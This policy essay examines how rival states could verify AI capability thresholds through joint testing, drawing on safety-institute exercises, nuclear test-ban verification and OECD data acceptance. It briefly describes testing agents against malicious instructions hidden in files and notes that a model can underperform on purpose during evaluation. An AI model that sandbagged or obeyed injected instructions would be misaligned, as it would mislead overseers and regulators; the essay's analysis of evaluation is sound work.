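Sharing methods can improve everyone's tests, but it cannot determine whether a system is above or below a threshold. Parallel testing can do so if both states can obtain the model and the agreement has a rule for scores that differ. Testing together gives a binding threshold its firmest basis, because a state would find it hard to dispute a finding later if its own staff had chosen the prompts and read the transcripts. It also requires the most access, which for a closed frontier model means letting a rival's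 experts work on it. Mutual acceptance saves the most labour, since each model needs only one assessment, but it depends on confidence in the other side's laboratories. It is therefore a poor starting point for rivals that have never tested anything together.

### The network's three exercises

Most practical experience with joint testing comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies. The network formed in November 2024 and has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

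| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (hacking) |
| Other participants | Other members gave advice | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each strand |
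| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Safety in ten languages, hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking |

The first exercise was mainly parallel testing. Three institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores side by side. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from each reply and how long they let the model reason, and Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

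The British and American teams had reported margins of error of about half a point for their scores. These margins accounted only for chance, but a software setting could move the result by six points. With a threshold at 93%, the same model would have been exempt in Singapore and covered in Washington until someone compared the code.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American team scored 82.7 after spending extra time refining its prompts, while Singapore scored 77.5 and Britain 73.3 with basic instructions. These gaps came from differences in elicitation, not from mistakes that could be corrected. The institutes suggested that teams register their methods before testing, agree on how to report negative results, and publish the range of scores that different prompts produce.

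The second exercise compared models' safety in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the institutes produced 6,000 translated prompts and ran more than 130,000 prompts related to hacking. They used one AI model to judge the answers. In the third exercise they used two, so that they could compare the judges with each other as well as with people.

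The third exercise came closest to joint testing because the institutes divided one project among themselves. Singapore ran the tests on fraud and data leaks, France and Kenya contributed tasks, and national teams checked results in their own languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving AI agents simulated tools and recording whether the agents refused harmful requests, ignored malicious instructions hidden in files and asked for clarification when a task was risky. In some cases, an agent that could not use its tools properly also failed the safety test, so the score mixed poor judgement with poor ability.

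The AI judges were unreliable. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judge disagreed with the human assessors on about 23% of the tasks and the other on about 28%, and that in most languages the judges were more lenient than the assessors. If two states used different judges, they could reach different scores from identical transcripts.

For the hacking strand, the British, Australian and EU teams first agreed on common settings, then each varied different ones. One model became less accurate as the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could produce per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, added almost no successes. The agents ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI suggests that testers consider leaving out tasks on which such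 faults repeatedly cause failures. That choice could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and faults affected 24 of its 60 failures, it scores 40% with those 24 tasks included and 53% without them.

The participants said they were more concerned with how to test agents than with how capable the models were. They withheld the models' names, used few models and warned that their statistics were weak. Their scores therefore could not have supported a legal finding, but the exercise identified many of the test settings that a treaty would have to specify.

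The network does not appear to have run a fourth exercise by December 2026. Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, which lists the institute's activities up to May 2026, includes no joint tests later than those reported in July 2025. The network has turned to sharing methods instead. After discussions in San Diego in December 2025, it issued its first common guidance in July 2026, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Britain and the United States tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together that month, but they did so as two allies, without China.

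### When two teams reach opposite verdicts

Suppose an agreement covers any model that can complete at least 45% of a certain kind of task. Two states each test the same model on 100 tasks of their own choosing. One state scores it at 42% and the other at 50%, so the first finds it exempt and the second finds it covered.

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 5 points for both teams. The 95% intervals run from 32 to 52% and from 40 to 60%, and both contain the threshold. The standard error of the difference between the teams is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or 7.0 points. If both teams were measuring the same ability, chance alone would produce a gap of 8 points or more about a quarter of the time, so neither side has good grounds to accuse the other of cheating.

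More tasks would narrow the intervals. A team needs about 1,040 tasks to distinguish a score of 42% from a threshold of 45%. But if both teams ran 1,000 tasks and still got 42% and 50%, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. They would then know that they were testing differently, as the American and British teams were on SQuAD2.0, and that running more tasks would not bring their scores closer.

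Testing the same model on the same 100 tasks helps two teams find why their results differ. Suppose both teams' runs succeed on 40 tasks, both fail on 48, only the first team's run succeeds on two, and only the second's succeeds on ten. The totals are 42 and 50, and the results differ on 12 tasks. If the teams' methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur only about 4% of the time. The teams can read the pairs of transcripts from those 12 tasks and look for a faulty tool or a better prompt.

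Shared tasks are worse than separate ones for estimating the model's actual capability, because if the 100 tasks happen to be unusually easy, both teams will score the model too high. The combined score is 46% in both cases, but its standard error is 4.7 points with the shared tasks above, compared with 3.5 points with separate tasks. Negotiators could combine the two approaches by giving both teams a large common set and requiring each to add some tasks of its own.

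The agreement still needs a rule for disputed results. The table shows how often four possible rules would cover a model whose true success rate is 5 points below or above the threshold, if the teams use separate tasks and equally good methods.

| The model is covered if | True rate 40% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A single team scores it at 45% or more | 18% | 86% |
| Either of two teams does | 33% | 98% |
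| Both teams do | 3% | 75% |
| The combined score is 45% or more | 9% | 93% |

If both teams must agree before a model is covered, a state can protect its own model by testing it badly. Letting either team trigger coverage removes that incentive and suits a test that sets only a lower bound on ability, but it allows a hostile state to burden its rival's developers with false alarms. Combining the two teams' scores produces fewer errors than relying on a single team, although a state could still lower the combined score by testing poorly.

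A compromise is to treat scores near the threshold as unresolved. A model could be exempt if its combined score was below 40% and covered if it was above 50%, while a score in between could lead to a larger test on shared tasks, with both teams present. The model at 46% would fall in the middle range, so its developer might have to keep the weights secure and postpone release until the second test, which is a tolerable burden for a few weeks. The agreement would also have to name someone to settle any remaining disagreement between the teams, or the side that benefited from delay could prolong the dispute.

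### What the United States and China have discussed

China does not belong to the network, and no Chinese institution is listed as a participant in its three exercises, although the second and third included tests in Mandarin. The American and Chinese governments talked about AI several times in 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that, at their Beijing summit in May, the two sides discussed a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

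The United States and China came closest to joint testing in November. Before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be sharing methods rather than joint testing. After the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on testing. Trump had meanwhile rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

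There is no public sign that the two states have tested a model together or negotiated over doing so. Rival companies in one country have found it difficult too. According to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude a deal.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site to settle a dispute about a threshold. In July 1974, the two governments had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The limit was to apply from March 1976. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.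 Under the treaty, they would exchange data about their test sites only after ratification, so until then each side had to estimate the other's yields from far away.

Seismologists estimated them from the strength of the shock waves. The magnitude *m* of an explosion with yield *Y* is roughly

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *b* is about 0.75 and *a* depends on the rock. American scientists knew *a* for Nevada, where they knew the yields of their own tests. But hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave, while the older, colder rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through. The same explosion therefore registered perhaps 0.35 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula there would overstate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or 2.9, and mistake a permitted test of 150 kilotons for one of about 440.

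American officials knew they had to correct for the rock, but experts disagreed about by how much. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists outside the government thought the correction was too small and that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. Recording more explosions from abroad could not settle the disagreement, because the same error affected every estimate. The problem was more like the Singaporean and American teams' disagreement over GSM8K than like chance error in a test of 100 tasks.

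The administration also argued that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, and wanted to use an American method called CORRTEX at the test site. Technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Soviet negotiators preferred seismology, and the two countries tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment.

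Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The two sides had planned for each explosion to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The hosts also took their own measurements, and seismic stations recorded the waves. Each side gave the other the yields of five earlier tests so that seismologists could calibrate their formulas.

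One explosion of known yield at a site removes most of the uncertainty about the rock. If a test of 120 kilotons registers magnitude 6.00 and a later one at the same place registers 6.05, the later yield is about 120 × 10^(0.05/0.75), or 140 kilotons. The calculation doesn't require *a* because it is the same for both explosions.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) credits the experiment with helping arms-control agreements progress. In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that let each side take measurements on site when the other planned a test above 50 kilotons. By the time the treaty came into force that December, the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so the new rules had little practical use.

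States could calibrate AI tests in a similar way. Each could test an open model that both already hold, then compare results to see whether one team consistently gets lower scores. This would expose no secret model, and they could repeat it as often as they liked. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for instance, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their more important long-range ones. For AI, an open model a year or two old would be a sensible place to start.

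The treaty's tolerance for small errors is also worth copying. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either could ask for consultations. An AI agreement could treat a slight breach of its threshold the same way, as long as the developer reported it and kept the model secure.

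The calibration would carry over less well. The rock under Semipalatinsk is the same for every test, but a setting that suits one AI model may not suit the next, as the network found when it varied randomness. A team whose measurement is 6 points too low on the reference model might be 15 points too low on a new one, so the states would have to repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.

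AI tests also differ from nuclear tests because a model can underperform, and a visiting team would then see only the poor result. A country can muffle the seismic waves from a small nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, but a nearby cable will still register the energy the bomb releases.

The experiment also helped scientists assess explosions that no foreign visitors attended. If the Soviet Union had shown the Americans a small bomb and tested a larger one the following month, seismic stations abroad would have recorded the larger explosion, and scientists would have been better able to interpret the signal. AI has no comparable check, because a hidden model emits no signal that reveals its capabilities.

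### What a rival could learn

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They judge that cooperating on evaluations and shared infrastructure is harder than cooperating on verification methods and common protocols, but they do not conclude that states should avoid it.

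The risk of helping a rival is serious because elicitation is also useful outside testing. If one state's experts know a technique that makes a model twice as good at finding software flaws, they cannot demonstrate it without teaching it to the other side, which could use it on its own models the next day. A state might therefore hold back its best methods, and the joint test would understate what the model can do.

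Tests for weapons capabilities can also expose a government's secrets. To judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is useful, testers need to know which steps are difficult, so a list of their best questions would show a rival what their government knows. A test on a country's own power grid could show where the grid is weak. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours as much openness as possible about evaluations but would withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking. If two rivals both withheld such data, neither could fully check the tests that matter most to a threshold for weapons.

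These risks depend on the subject of the test and on the model. Two states risk very little by running a public hacking benchmark on an open model, and Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably does not expose sensitive information. A hidden weakness in the software is less likely to go unnoticed if both sides can read the code and someone pays outsiders to look for flaws. The risks are much greater if a Chinese team works on an unreleased American model, or an American team on an unreleased Chinese one.

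Nuclear negotiators faced a smaller version of this problem. A cable close to a bomb could pick up information about the weapon's design, so the 1990 protocol allowed the host to use devices that blocked such signals without affecting the yield measurement. Bucknall and colleagues give a similar example in the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from aircraft with certified sensors of limited resolution. Secured hardware could provide some of the same protection for AI by returning only a score. But a visitor who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model performed as well as it could, and the host would most want to hide the transcripts that would help show this.

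Whether the exchange is worthwhile therefore depends on what each state gets in return. A government that leads by a wide margin would give up more knowledge than it gained, and Bessent's insistence that American laboratories keep their lead suggests that Washington sees itself in that position. The same government might still accept the loss if a joint finding kept a rival from deploying a system that could help terrorists make a weapon. It would have less reason to do so if the finding only triggered paperwork.

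### Accepting another country's laboratories

Chemical regulation is a working example of mutual acceptance. Before a company can sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical, governments usually want evidence of its toxicity, and without an agreement each might require its own animal tests. In 1981 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a binding decision on the mutual acceptance of data. Members must accept test data from a laboratory in another member country if it used the OECD's published methods and followed its principles of good laboratory practice. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

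Acceptance depends on inspection. The principles grew out of American rules adopted after investigators found in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had falsified safety studies. A laboratory must now keep a study plan, the raw data and records of every change, and have staff who check the work independently of the scientists doing it. National inspectors visit the laboratories and audit individual studies, and teams from other countries evaluate the inspectors. An official in Tokyo who accepts a toxicity study from Germany relies on all these checks, and can ask for an audit if a result looks suspicious.

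The governments agree to accept data, but each still decides whether a chemical is safe enough to sell. That division would suit an AI agreement at an early stage. Two states could accept that a model completed 46% of a set of tasks under stated conditions while disagreeing about whether it was dangerous. For a binding threshold, they would also have to agree in advance on how to interpret the result.

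AI testing does not yet have the methods that such a system requires. The OECD's test guidelines specify in detail how to expose an animal to a chemical and what to measure, and many remain in use for years. The network's July 2026 guidance is a first step toward similar methods for AI. It covers benchmark choice, settings, scoring, elicitation and record-keeping, but it is only advice to outside evaluators, and governments do not have to accept the results of evaluators who follow it. Any detailed standard for AI testing would also need revision every few months as models and tools changed.

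Inspection could still remove some reasons for distrust. An inspector can confirm that a laboratory saved every transcript, kept to its registered test plan and reported its failed runs. These checks would have caught the software settings that lowered Singapore's first score, and would make it harder to submit only the convenient results. They would do much less to show that the testers had drawn out a model's full ability, because a laboratory can follow every written rule and still use a weak prompt.

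The OECD system also began among countries that were on good terms and wanted cheaper trade. It later admitted non-members, including India and Brazil, once they had working inspection programmes. China had not joined by 2024.

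## Whether capability thresholds are less conventional than compute figures

Two states that accept the same test score still have to agree on which scores make a model dangerous. Someone therefore has to pick the number in a capability threshold, just as someone picked 10^25 FLOP for a compute threshold. Supporters of capability thresholds can say that an ability to cause harm is real, while a compute figure is only a number. Whether a capability threshold is as conventional as a compute figure depends on what "conventional" means.

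### Connection, break and alternatives

Any threshold raises three separate questions. Is the quantity it measures connected to the harm? Is there a natural break at the line, so that cases on either side differ in kind? Could the parties have chosen another line that worked about as well?

| Rule | Connected to the harm? | Natural break at the line? | Would another line serve as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
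| Drive on the left | No | No | Yes, the right |
| Keep water pipes above 0 °C | Yes | Yes, water freezes there | No |
| Drive with at most 80 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood (England) | Yes | No | Yes, within a range |

People who call a compute figure arbitrary may be answering any of these questions. Some mean that computation harms nobody by itself, and others that nothing special happens at 10^25 operations. Neither complaint shows that the threshold is useless. A legal limit of 80 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood keeps dangerous drivers off the road, even though a driver at 81 mg is hardly drunker than one at 79.

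The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard answer to the last question in *Convention* (1969). He held that a regular way of behaving is a convention if people follow it because they expect others to, and would have followed some alternative if they had expected others to follow that instead. All of this must be common knowledge among them. For example, if a telephone call is cut off, it doesn't matter whether the original caller or the other person rings back, as long as both expect the same one to do it.

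Treaty thresholds only partly fit Lewis's account. States that want an agreement need a common line, and most would accept 2 × 10^25 FLOP if everyone else did. The state with the largest models would prefer a higher line, but Lewis allows for some conflict as long as agreement matters more than where the line lies. The bigger difference is in compliance. A driver who switches sides alone will crash, so drivers have their own reason to follow the convention, whereas a state that secretly trains a forbidden model may gain from it. Lewis's account therefore helps explain how states could settle on a line, but not why they would keep to it.

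The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in rivals. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had made no arrangement. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The only advantage of either answer was that it stood out, so each person could expect the other to think of it.

Schelling thought that limits in war often hold for the same reason. Armies in the Second World War largely refrained from using gas against each other. Both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, while allowing "a little gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Once one side has crossed a conspicuous line, there may be no obvious place to stop. On this view, a conventional line can still be very valuable, because each rival can see it and knows that the other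 does too.

### How much plutonium makes a bomb

Nuclear inspectors use a threshold that looks far less conventional than any figure for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian plants to weapons, and it plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of each material. The agency's 2022 definition, quoted in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Both figures include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing.

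Nuclear material has a real physical threshold, because any given bomb design needs a minimum mass of it for an explosive chain reaction. But that minimum depends on how strongly the bomb compresses the metal, and therefore on the designer's skill. Cochran and Paine (1995) estimated the plutonium needed for bombs of different yields and argued that the IAEA's values were much too high. They wrote their study, *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

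| Yield | Low technical capability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1.5 kg | 1 kg |
| 10 kilotons | 5 kg | 3 kg | 2 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3.5 kg | 3 kg |

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used 6.1 kg of plutonium and yielded about 20 kilotons. Cochran and Paine calculated that the same design with 3 kg would still have yielded about one kiloton. In 1951 the United States tested devices with 1 to 2 kg and got about the same yield. Cochran and Paine therefore asked the IAEA to cut its values about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

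The choice between a threshold of 8 kg of plutonium and one of 1 kg affects when inspectors must act. In Cochran and Paine's example, a fuel plant cannot account for 15 kg of plutonium a year, which its operators believe is stuck in the equipment. If they can measure the stuck material only to within 10%, the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. It exceeds 1 kg within the first year but takes about five years to approach 8 kg, so inspectors using the lower threshold would have to demand a shutdown and clean-out four years sooner.

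The IAEA did not deny that a bomb could contain less than 8 kg. Its spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Cochran and Paine reprint, that the agency had long known its estimates were too high, but that its member states "set the benchmarks". The spokesman added that lower values could easily double the $68 million a year that the agency then spent on inspections. In its formal reply, the IAEA said that it had reviewed the values repeatedly and found too little reason to change them, given the costs of inspection as well as the physics. It added that its inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, including one of less than 8 kg.

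Outside experts also disagreed. The physicist Richard Garwin wanted the plutonium value lowered to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could make a bomb with so little and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". American regulators already applied their strictest security rules to holdings of 2 kg of plutonium, so two official bodies had used the same physics to set different thresholds for different purposes.

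A significant quantity depends on choices about the bomb's yield, the builder's skill, the allowance for waste and the cost of inspection, but physics limits the range. The serious proposals for plutonium ran from 1 to 8 kg, a factor of eight, and nobody could have defended 10 grams or a ton. The draft treaties that would ban AI training above a compute threshold differ by a factor of a thousand. One measure of how conventional a threshold is, then, is the width of the range within which informed people could reasonably have put it.

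### The case for capability

The argument that a capability threshold has a firmer basis than a compute figure runs as follows:

1. An agreement on advanced AI exists to prevent certain harms.
2. A threshold is better grounded the more closely the quantity it measures is connected to those harms.
3. What a system can do is more closely connected to them than how much computation went into training it.
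4. A capability threshold is therefore better grounded than a compute threshold.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true of abilities themselves. A model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen contributes to the harm, while compute matters only because it helped produce that ability, and the amount required keeps falling. But regulators measure test scores, and a score is also a proxy if the tasks are poor stand-ins for making a pathogen. In that case, the third premise holds only if the test tracks the danger better than compute does. That is likely for a good test of a specific danger, much less certain for a general capability index, and doubtful for pretraining loss.

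Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion concerns only the quantity measured. It does not show that there is a natural break at any particular score or that one cut-off is better than those near it. Suppose novices succeed at a harmful task 19% of the time with one model and 21% with another. If a thousand people try with each model, the first leads to 190 successes and the second to 210. The harm is about a tenth greater with the second model, but there is no sudden increase at 20%.

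Automated AI research may be an exception. Suppose that each unit of progress enables AI systems to produce *r* further units. If *r* is less than 1, one unit contributed by people leads to a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

This total is 2 units when *r* is 0.5 and 10 units when *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit, and progress sustains itself until chips or something else runs short. A nuclear chain reaction follows the same mathematics, so *r* = 1 would be a real break. In this simple model, the doubled speed of progress in Anthropic's threshold for AI research corresponds to *r* = 0.5, and the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's to *r* = 0.8. Both values are below the break, which is sensible for a warning. Nobody yet knows how to measure *r* reliably, or whether it stays constant as research gets harder.

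### The choices inside a capability threshold

To turn an ability into a threshold, drafters have to choose the task, the people used for comparison, the required success rate, the effort testers put into elicitation, and the cut-off. METR's time horizons rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, and METR publishes enough detail for outsiders to see how much these choices affect each result. It designed time horizons to track progress, not to serve as legal limits.

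A model's measured capability depends partly on which tasks are used to test it. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new selection of tasks and to chance, and thinks the new collection is better but probably measures something slightly different. A three-hour threshold would have exempted GPT-5 under the old collection and covered it under the new one, although the model was the same.

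METR also keeps most of its tasks private. METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all tasks, but 7 hours and 11 minutes on the private ones. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the gap mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect a score, since Opus 4.6 did especially well on a handful of public ones. A treaty could reasonably use either set.

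The choice between types of task can matter even more. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes, so models tend to improve on those tasks first. A threshold based on them will usually apply earlier than one based on tasks that require judgement.

A model's time horizon depends on whose completion times it is compared with. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses times from people it describes as skilled professionals who have about five years' relevant experience on average but are new to the project. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. People who already knew the project would usually be faster. If these insiders needed a third of the time for every task, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have a four-hour horizon when measured against them. Neither group is the correct one in general.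 A company deciding whether to replace its own engineers would want to use insiders' times, while a regulator worried about outsiders attacking an unfamiliar network might prefer newcomers' times.

**The success rate.** In METR's formula, the task length at which a model succeeds with probability *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

where *h* is its 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4. METR published these horizons for four models from the winter of 2025–26.

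| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |

Negotiators who moved from 50% to 80% reliability could lower the cut-off to compensate for the shorter horizons, but this would not undo the change in the models' order. A threshold of ten hours at 50% would cover only Opus 4.6, and one of 80 minutes at 80% would cover only Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 99%, the formula would put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a single faulty one could distort the result.

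The order also depends on the statistical method. METR lets *β* differ between models, but it found that a single value for all models predicted results on unseen tasks slightly better. With a common *β*, every model would have the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, so Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank in the same order at both levels. Across several reasonable methods, estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% reliability and about 2 at 80%.

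A 50% success rate can also mean different things for different attackers. On tasks about as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who needs a task in the failing third gains nothing from trying again, but one who can choose among targets may need only the tasks that always work. Drafters have to decide which kind of attacker the percentage is meant to describe.

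**Elicitation.** METR tries several kinds of agent software on a small set of tasks, chooses one, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set, within a limit on time and text. Another tester could stop sooner or continue for months. When METR moved its tests from its own software to a British framework, GPT-4o's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of that was noise, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software.

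METR's curves are smooth, so they give no reason to set the cut-off at ten hours rather than 20 or 40. The data may not even show which of these limits a model has crossed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three.

An agreement's purpose settles some of these choices. Drafters worried about novices have a reason to test novices, and drafters worried about hackers who can easily retry have a reason to accept a low success rate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises legislators to state the outcome they want before they choose a threshold, and to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. But a purpose such as preventing biological terrorism cannot determine whether the success rate should be 15% or 25%.

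Compute counts also depend on choices, such as whether to include repeated calculations or the compute used to generate synthetic text. In the available examples, these choices change the total by perhaps a quarter or a half. They are also accounting rules, so two engineers can apply them to the same records and get the same answer. A capability threshold involves more choices, and some of them, such as how to prompt a model, are hard to specify fully.

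### Scales and pass marks

A threshold on a capability index seems especially arbitrary because a unit of capability isn't something anyone can observe in the world. Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that absolute values mean nothing by themselves.

Arbitrary units do not make a threshold arbitrary. Water freezes at the same temperature whether it is written as 0°C or 32°F. Similarly, a rule that covers every model more capable than GPT-5 covers the same models whether the scale puts GPT-5 at 150 or 2.7. The units matter mainly because they make some numbers stand out, so negotiators would be more likely to settle on 150 than on 2.7.

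The spacing between scores is a deeper problem. The index assumes that success on every test rises with ability along the same S-shaped curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The order of the models would hardly change, so the rule about GPT-5 would still work. A safety margin of five points would be less reliable, because five points near the top of the scale might not represent the same improvement as five points lower down. Adding new results can also slightly shift the scores of models whose own results have not changed.

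Negotiators could avoid some of these difficulties by naming a reference model and comparing new models with it. Metrologists used a similar method for the kilogram, which was defined until 2019 as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. The parties would have to preserve the reference model and keep it running. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available.

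Examiners have long had to decide where on a scale to set the pass mark. In one common method, which the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971, a panel of judges imagines a candidate who is only just competent. Each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly, then adds up the estimates. If three judges get totals of 38, 45 and 52 for a test of 100 questions, the pass mark is their average, 45. A fourth judge with a total of 61 would raise it to 49. The judges usually discuss their differences and look at real results before a second round of estimates.

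In 1978 the statistician Gene Glass argued that all methods of setting a pass mark are either openly arbitrary or rest on arbitrary premises. James Popham, an expert on educational testing, replied that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. Likewise, a panel of virologists who explain their reasons and examine transcripts can set a better AI threshold than a diplomat who picks a round number. But examiners know what a borderline candidate is like because they have taught hundreds of them. Nobody has comparable experience of a model that is only just able to cause a catastrophe, so a panel on AI would rely much more on imagination.

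### Two earlier limits on performance

Arms-control negotiators have previously defined weapons by what they can do. In 1987 seven Western governments formed the Missile Technology Control Regime to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its strictest controls apply to any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. The founders took 500 kg as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km as a distance that would matter strategically even in a compact region. They had reasons for both figures, but 450 kg and 350 km would have worked about as well.

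The main dispute was about what "able" means. In the early 1990s the United States imposed sanctions over China's transfer of M-11 missile technology to Pakistan. China maintained that the missile fell within the limits because its advertised range was just under 300 km. But it could reportedly carry about 800 kg that far, and would go further with a 500 kg load. In October 1994 China accepted that the limit referred to a missile's "inherent capability", meaning the range it could reach with a 500 kg payload, whatever range its maker advertised.

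Under that interpretation, a weapon is judged by what it could do after an easy change, much as an AI test with safeguards disabled measures what a thief could do with the weights. This was workable for rockets because engineers can use a rocket's size, engine and fuel to estimate how far it will fly with a lighter load. There is no similar formula for estimating what a language model could do with better prompts.

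The limits also influenced what companies built. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just below both figures. The original limits did not fit chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter than a nuclear warhead, so in 1993 the regime's members extended the guidelines to missiles intended to carry them. In 2020 the United States decided on its own to relax its treatment of slower drones that met the 500 kg and 300 km criteria, because American companies were losing sales.

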